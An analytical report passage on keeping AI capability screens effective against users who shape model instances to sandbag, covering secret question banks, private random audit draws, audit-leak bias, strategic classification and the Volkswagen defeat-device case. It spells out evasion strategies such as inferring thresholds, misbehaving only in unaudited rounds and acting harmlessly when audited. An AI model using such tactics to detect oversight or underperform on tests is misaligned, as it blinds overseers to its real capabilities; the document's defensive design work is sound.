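Of the details an operator can keep secret, users learn the questions fastest. Suppose the operator has a bank of 1,000 questions and gives each instance 20 of them at random. A user with ten instances would see about 18% of the bank in one round and about 91% after twelve rounds, unless the operator replaced some of the questions. Hiding the questions also does little against a password-locked instance.

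The threshold is also hard to keep secret. Each pass or fail can halve its possible range, so about seven results can locate it to within a point on a 100-point scale. Until then, an evader can aim for a lower score to be safe.

Hiding the scored features is more useful, because an evader who knows about a check for odd answer patterns can avoid producing them. Users would need many results to work out which features count, especially if the operator changes them occasionally.

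Screening at random times prevents users from preparing for a known date. The follow-up rate is harder for them to learn, because they see only the evaders that the operator catches. At a 12.5% follow-up rate, with a full test that detects 80% of evaders, users who pooled results from 100 evading instances would expect about ten detections. From ten detections, they could infer only that the chance of detection was between about 5% and 18%.

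The random draw is the only secret on the list that renews itself completely every round.

### A public rate with a private draw

Commitment requires that users know and believe the follow-up rate, but they don't need to know which instances the operator will choose. If the operator publishes a rate of 13% and keeps the draw private, every evading instance faces a 13% chance of a full test, and the user can't reduce that chance by waiting to see the list of chosen instances.

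Outsiders can still check that the operator keeps its promise. Before each round, the operator could give an independent body a sealed file containing the starting value for its random-number generator. After the full tests, that body could open the file, repeat the draw and confirm that the operator had tested the instances drawn.

*A benchmark for strategic auditee gaming under continuous compliance monitoring* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) simulates a related problem, in which a regulated company reports a figure between 0 and 1 in each of twelve rounds and an auditor checks the figure in some of them. The rounds represent six years of half-yearly reports under the European Union's rules for large online platforms. All the data are synthetic, and Burnat and Davidson chose several settings to trigger the kinds of misreporting they wanted to study.

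They programmed five ways of misreporting:

- reporting the figure from two rounds earlier
- adding 0.05 to the true figure every time
- choosing the most favourable of five estimates
- adding 0.05 and basing the report on 100 cases instead of 1,000 whenever the true figure falls below 0.40
- adding 0.05 only in rounds that the auditor won't check.

They tested these against five audit policies. Under the first three, the auditor checked one fixed round, every third round, or four rounds chosen at random. Under the fourth, the auditor checked every third round and also flagged any report based on fewer than 500 cases. Under the fifth, the auditor began with two scheduled audits and switched to auditing every round after finding a gap above 0.04.

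The auditor flags a gap between the reported and true figures if it exceeds

1.96 × √(*m*(1 − *m*)/*n*),

where *m* is the reported figure and *n* the number of cases behind it. When *m* is 0.5, the limit is about 0.031 with 1,000 cases and 0.098 with 100. The auditor therefore catches a company that always adds 0.05 to a report based on 1,000 cases at the first audit.

Misreporting can escape detection in two ways. It can happen only in unaudited rounds, where the auditor never sees a gap, or the report can contain so few cases that the auditor can't distinguish the gap from chance. More frequent audits help with the first problem but not the second. In the simulation, requiring at least 500 cases exposed reports with too few cases at the first audit, while the other four policies never did. But a minimum would also flag an honest company that had only a few cases to report.

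The company that misreported only in unaudited rounds escaped detection under all five policies when it knew the schedule. Choosing the rounds at random made no difference, because the auditor then disclosed which ones it had chosen. When the auditor published the policy but kept the draw private, the company could no longer use this strategy. Burnat and Davidson then tested two other strategies, and the auditor caught both in all 30 runs. A company that misreported in every round was caught after 1.3 rounds on average, and one that guessed the schedule and behaved honestly in the guessed rounds was caught after 2.1. The chance of guessing all four audited rounds correctly is 1 in 495.

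The benchmark has no payoffs, so it can't show what a rational company would do, and another strategy might do better than these two. Still, the logic behind the result also applies to the fleet. A user can reliably avoid full tests only by knowing when or where they will happen.

Full tests can also provide too little evidence, and a private draw doesn't solve that. By the same formula, a full test of 20 tasks could miss a 20-point difference from an expected score of 50%, while a test of 200 tasks would reveal differences above about 7 points. An operator should set a minimum number of completed tasks and count any instance that falls short as untested, not as harmless.

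### What happens when the draw leaks

A leaked draw also invalidates the estimate of how many evaders remain. *Blindfold* (Zhu, Zuo and Sun, 2026) analyses audits that check a random share of an AI agent's actions and weight the results to estimate how often it breaks a rule. The weighting is valid only if the agent can't tell, before it acts, which actions the auditor will check.

Let *a* be the share audited, *v₁* the agent's violation rate when audited and *v₀* its rate when not audited. The estimate settles around *v₁*, but the true overall rate is *av₁* + (1 − *a*)*v₀*. The estimate is therefore too low by

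(1 − *a*)(*v₀* − *v₁*).

Zhu and colleagues show that the difference *v₀* − *v₁* is at most *D*, which measures how well the agent can tell audited cases from the rest. *D* is 0 if the two look identical to the agent and 1 if it can always tell them apart. The worst possible error is (1 − *a*)*D*. Analyzing the audited cases alone can't remove this error, because they don't show what the agent does in the other cases.

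In a constructed example, the auditor checks 20% of 500 episodes and the agent knows which ones. The agent breaks the rule in 79.2% of all episodes, but the auditor's estimate of that rate is 0.0%, with a 95% upper limit of only 6.1%.

Auditing more instances doesn't make the estimate reliable again, and it can make the operator much more confident in a wrong answer. Suppose users in the evaded fleet know the draw and make their instances harmless whenever they are chosen. If the operator tests 440 of the 9,469 passed instances, about 57 evaders remain, along with the 4 instances that the screen missed by accident. Finding none in the sample would give an upper limit of about 65, just high enough to include these 61. If the operator tests 2,000 instead, about 47 evaders and the 4 accidental misses remain, but finding none would lower the limit to 14, far below the actual total of about 51.

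An agent may not take full advantage of a leak. In one experiment by Zhu and colleagues, the agent could tell perfectly whether it was being audited, but its violation rate differed by only 7.5 percentage points between audited and unaudited cases. Even so, in data resampled from their measurements, an upper limit that should nearly always have exceeded the unaudited violation rate did so less than 1% of the time. The agent was following an instruction to behave differently under audit, and they haven't shown that real models do this unprompted.

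The simplest protection is to make the random draw after the behaviour being audited is complete. The operator does this by saving copies of the instances that passed the screen before making the draw. Neither the user nor the instance can respond to a draw that hasn't happened yet, although a saved copy may still underperform on the full test.

### Whether to hide the follow-up rate

An operator could hide the audit rate as well as the draw. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti argue that, at the same cost, this deters no more gaming than announcing the rate if people respond rationally to the risk they expect. If people believe the rate is lower than it is, hiding it weakens deterrence while the audits cost just as much. In the fleet, a user who believes the rate is 5% will calculate that evasion is worth 0.6 on average and go ahead, even if the real rate is 13%.

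They allow two exceptions, both outside their model. One is *ambiguity aversion*, which means treating an unknown risk as worse than a known risk with the same average. A user who knows only that the rate lies between 5% and 20% might act as though it were 20% and not evade. The other is that users' beliefs may be correlated, for instance if news of one detection makes many of them raise their estimates together. The Uruguayan tax experiment suggests that fear of audits doesn't closely follow expected gains and losses, so ambiguity aversion could matter in practice. Nobody knows whether it would affect a model that sandbags of its own accord.

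The argument also assumes that people don't overestimate the follow-up rate. If an operator had the resources to follow up only 5% of passed instances, announcing that rate would deter none of the example's users, but hiding it might deter those who guessed it was above 12.5%. This advantage probably wouldn't last, because operators with high rates have good reason to announce them, so users may come to treat silence as a sign of a low rate.

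An operator should therefore publish its random-draw rate if it can sustain one high enough to deter evasion. Otherwise, it has a better case for keeping the rate secret, but it should expect the benefit to shrink as users compare results.

### Whether to hide how the screen works

The evidence on hiding a classification rule is more mixed. Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, studied a firm that hides its rule from people who try to infer it from other people's results. They give the example of SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company, whose secret formula volunteers tried to reconstruct from donated data. Ghalme and colleagues define the *price of opacity* as

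error with a hidden rule − error with a published rule.

The firm uses the same rule in both cases, and it designed the rule assuming that everyone knows it. A bank, for example, may set a high bar because it expects applicants to improve their figures before applying. If the rule is secret, creditworthy applicants may not realise they need to do this, or may stop just short of the bar. A small mistake about the rule can affect many people, because those who respond to it tend to end up close to the boundary.

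Ghalme and colleagues prove that secrecy must reduce accuracy if it changes the outcome for more than twice as many people as the published rule misclassifies. For example, if the published rule misclassifies 5% of people and secrecy changes the outcome for 12%, secrecy corrects the outcome for at most 5% of people and newly misclassifies at least 7%.

In a simulation, keeping the rule secret raised the error rate by about 50 percentage points when people had seen only a few earlier decisions, and by about 30 once they had seen around 100, after which the figure levelled off. With data on 20,222 loan requests from the lending site Prosper, the increase started at about 9 points and was still about 4 after each applicant had seen 4,096 decisions. Some honest applicants did badly. One would have been approved with her true figures, but most of her contacts had been refused loans, so she misjudged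 the rule, changed her figures and was refused.

Ghalme and colleagues also found cases where hiding a rule made its decisions more accurate, and their results suggest that a capability screen might be one. They prove that hiding a rule can change a person's outcome only from acceptance to rejection. In lending, many of the people rejected this way deserved to be accepted. In the fleet, acceptance means passing the screen, and 95% of harmless instances pass without special effort. Instances that need to know the rule to pass are more likely to be evaders, so rejecting them would usually be right.

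The screen wrongly flags 495 harmless instances, and secrecy would still keep their users from learning why and making harmless changes to avoid a full test in the next round. The operator would also know less about how evaders were adapting, because it couldn't predict what they believed about the screen.

An operator can publish several rules and choose between them at random for each case, instead of keeping one rule secret. *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers* (Geary and Gouk, 2025) proves that the best random mixture of rules is never less accurate than the best single rule, since a mixture can always assign one rule a probability of 1. A mixture is strictly more accurate if the best single rule still makes mistakes and at least two equally good rules have no best gaming strategy in common.

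Suppose the operator has two equally accurate forms of the screen. Passing is worth 1 to an evader, and shaping an instance to pass takes effort worth 0.6 for each form. If everyone knows which form the operator will use, the evader gains 0.4. If the operator chooses at random, an evader who prepares for one form passes half the time and loses 0.1 on average. An evader who prepares for both always passes but loses 0.2. The evader therefore does better not to try, even though both forms are public.

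Mixing two forms of a screen works only if preparing for one is little help with the other. If both forms consist of questions about computer intrusion, an instance that does badly on all such questions would pass either one. The operator would do better to combine forms that a single method of evasion can't easily beat, such as direct questions and practical programming tasks.

An institution that uses a random rule also has to commit to it. Braverman and Garg (2020), in *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification*, judge a rule by its accuracy minus the burden on qualified people of altering their features to be accepted. They show that the best rule by this measure has to include some randomness, but the institution using it has an incentive to drop the randomness afterwards. They suggest it may be easier to make the information noisier than to force an institution to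 keep to a random rule. Drawing each instance's questions from a large bank similarly adds noise to the information a screen collects.

A firm can also release selected information about its rule and keep the rest secret. Geary and Gouk describe a 2024 study by Cohen and colleagues in which the firm does this to influence what people believe about the rule and so limit gaming. An AI operator could, for instance, publish the subjects its screen covers but keep the questions and scored features private.

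### Volkswagen and the emissions test

Volkswagen's diesel cars show how badly a fixed, public test can fail. To approve new cars, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) ran them through standard driving cycles on a treadmill-like machine. According to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, Volkswagen sold about 590,000 diesel vehicles from model years 2009 to 2016 with software that detected emissions tests and turned on full emissions controls only during them. In normal driving, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted level of nitrogen oxides.

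Yacobucci (2015), in *EPA's In-Use Emissions Testing and Volkswagen's "Defeat Devices"*, explains that manufacturers had to test vehicles already in use, and that EPA tested a few dozen more each year at its own laboratory. EPA chose some of these at random and others because of complaints or earlier test data. Neither programme found anything wrong with Volkswagen's cars. Choosing cars at random was of little use because the software could recognise the test.

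Researchers at West Virginia University discovered the excess emissions by measuring them on the road. They were working for the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation that had heard of European diesels that passed laboratory tests but polluted far more in use. In a hearing transcript published by the U.S. House of Representatives (2016), a member of Congress said that the 2014 study had found emissions up to 35 times the standard. Michael Horn, who led Volkswagen's American business, agreed that the company had blamed technical problems and unexpected driving conditions, and that this explanation was false. Volkswagen recalled cars to fix the supposed fault, but California's regulator found that the repair hadn't worked. In September 2015, the company admitted using the software.

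EPA changed its approach the same month. Bunker (2015) warned manufacturers in a letter, *EPA Conducted Confirmatory Testing*, that the agency might test any vehicle under conditions that drivers could reasonably encounter in normal use, as well as on the standard cycles. Good Morning America quoted Christopher Grundler, who ran EPA's transportation and air quality office, as saying, "We aren't going to tell them what these tests are." According to Popular Science's *EPA Has ‘Long List’ Of Questions About New VW Software*, another official promised an "unpredictable EPA" that would make more spot checks on cars owned by individuals and rental companies.

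The emissions limits and standard cycles stayed public, and manufacturers knew there would be extra tests. EPA kept secret only the conditions of those tests, so software that recognised the standard cycles could no longer guarantee a pass. In November, EPA accused Volkswagen of using similar software in a second group of cars, with 3.0-litre engines, though it doesn't state in its timeline whether the new tests had exposed the software.

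Unannounced tests also need consequences. Fortune (2016) reported that Grundler told European lawmakers that regulators should test vehicles in use and have the authority to take enforcement action. In the United States, Volkswagen agreed to pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty and $1.5 billion to settle civil claims, in addition to its earlier settlements over the cars. A fleet operator can rarely impose losses nearly that large.

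The comparison is also limited because Volkswagen's cars emitted excess pollution whenever people drove them normally, so anyone with the right equipment could measure it. A shaped instance may behave harmlessly in nearly all its ordinary work and show the dangerous capability only when its user wants it, so even realistic, unannounced tests could miss it.

### The costs of secrecy

Secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to find mistakes in the screen. The university researchers could show that Volkswagen's emissions were too high because they knew the legal limits and could obtain the cars. If an AI operator hides its questions, scoring and threshold, outside researchers can't check whether the screen omits a subject or wrongly flags some kinds of customer more than others. Critics could identify weaknesses in EPA's procedures because the procedures were public. They had called them predictable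 and outdated, according to a news report carried by the Society of Environmental Journalists.

An independent body with confidential access could do some of this checking. It would need the full questions and results, and enough instances known to be capable to measure the screen's sensitivity itself. The operator could also publish questions after it stopped using them, which would let other researchers examine the screen without helping users prepare for the current version.

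Secret tests are also easier to dispute. Volkswagen spent more than a year blaming the on-road results on technical faults and unusual driving conditions, which would have been harder to do with a standard laboratory test. But innocent users can't easily challenge a false alarm if the operator won't say which tasks the instance completed. A reviewer who can see the evidence and repeat the test on the saved copy would give them a fair appeal without making the questions public.

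Replacing questions costs money every round. With the bank of 1,000, the operator would have to replace about 155 questions a round, chosen at random, to stop the user with ten instances from eventually knowing more than half the bank. Someone has to write each replacement and try it on instances known to be capable, or the operator won't know whether the old threshold still works. New questions also make it harder to tell whether a change in an instance's score comes from the instance or from the test.

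EPA avoided part of this problem by keeping its standard cycles and adding unannounced tests. An operator could give every instance a fixed set of questions, so that scores stay comparable, and a changing set that users haven't seen. An instance may do much better on one set simply because that set is easier for it, so a large difference should lead to a full test, not directly to a penalty.
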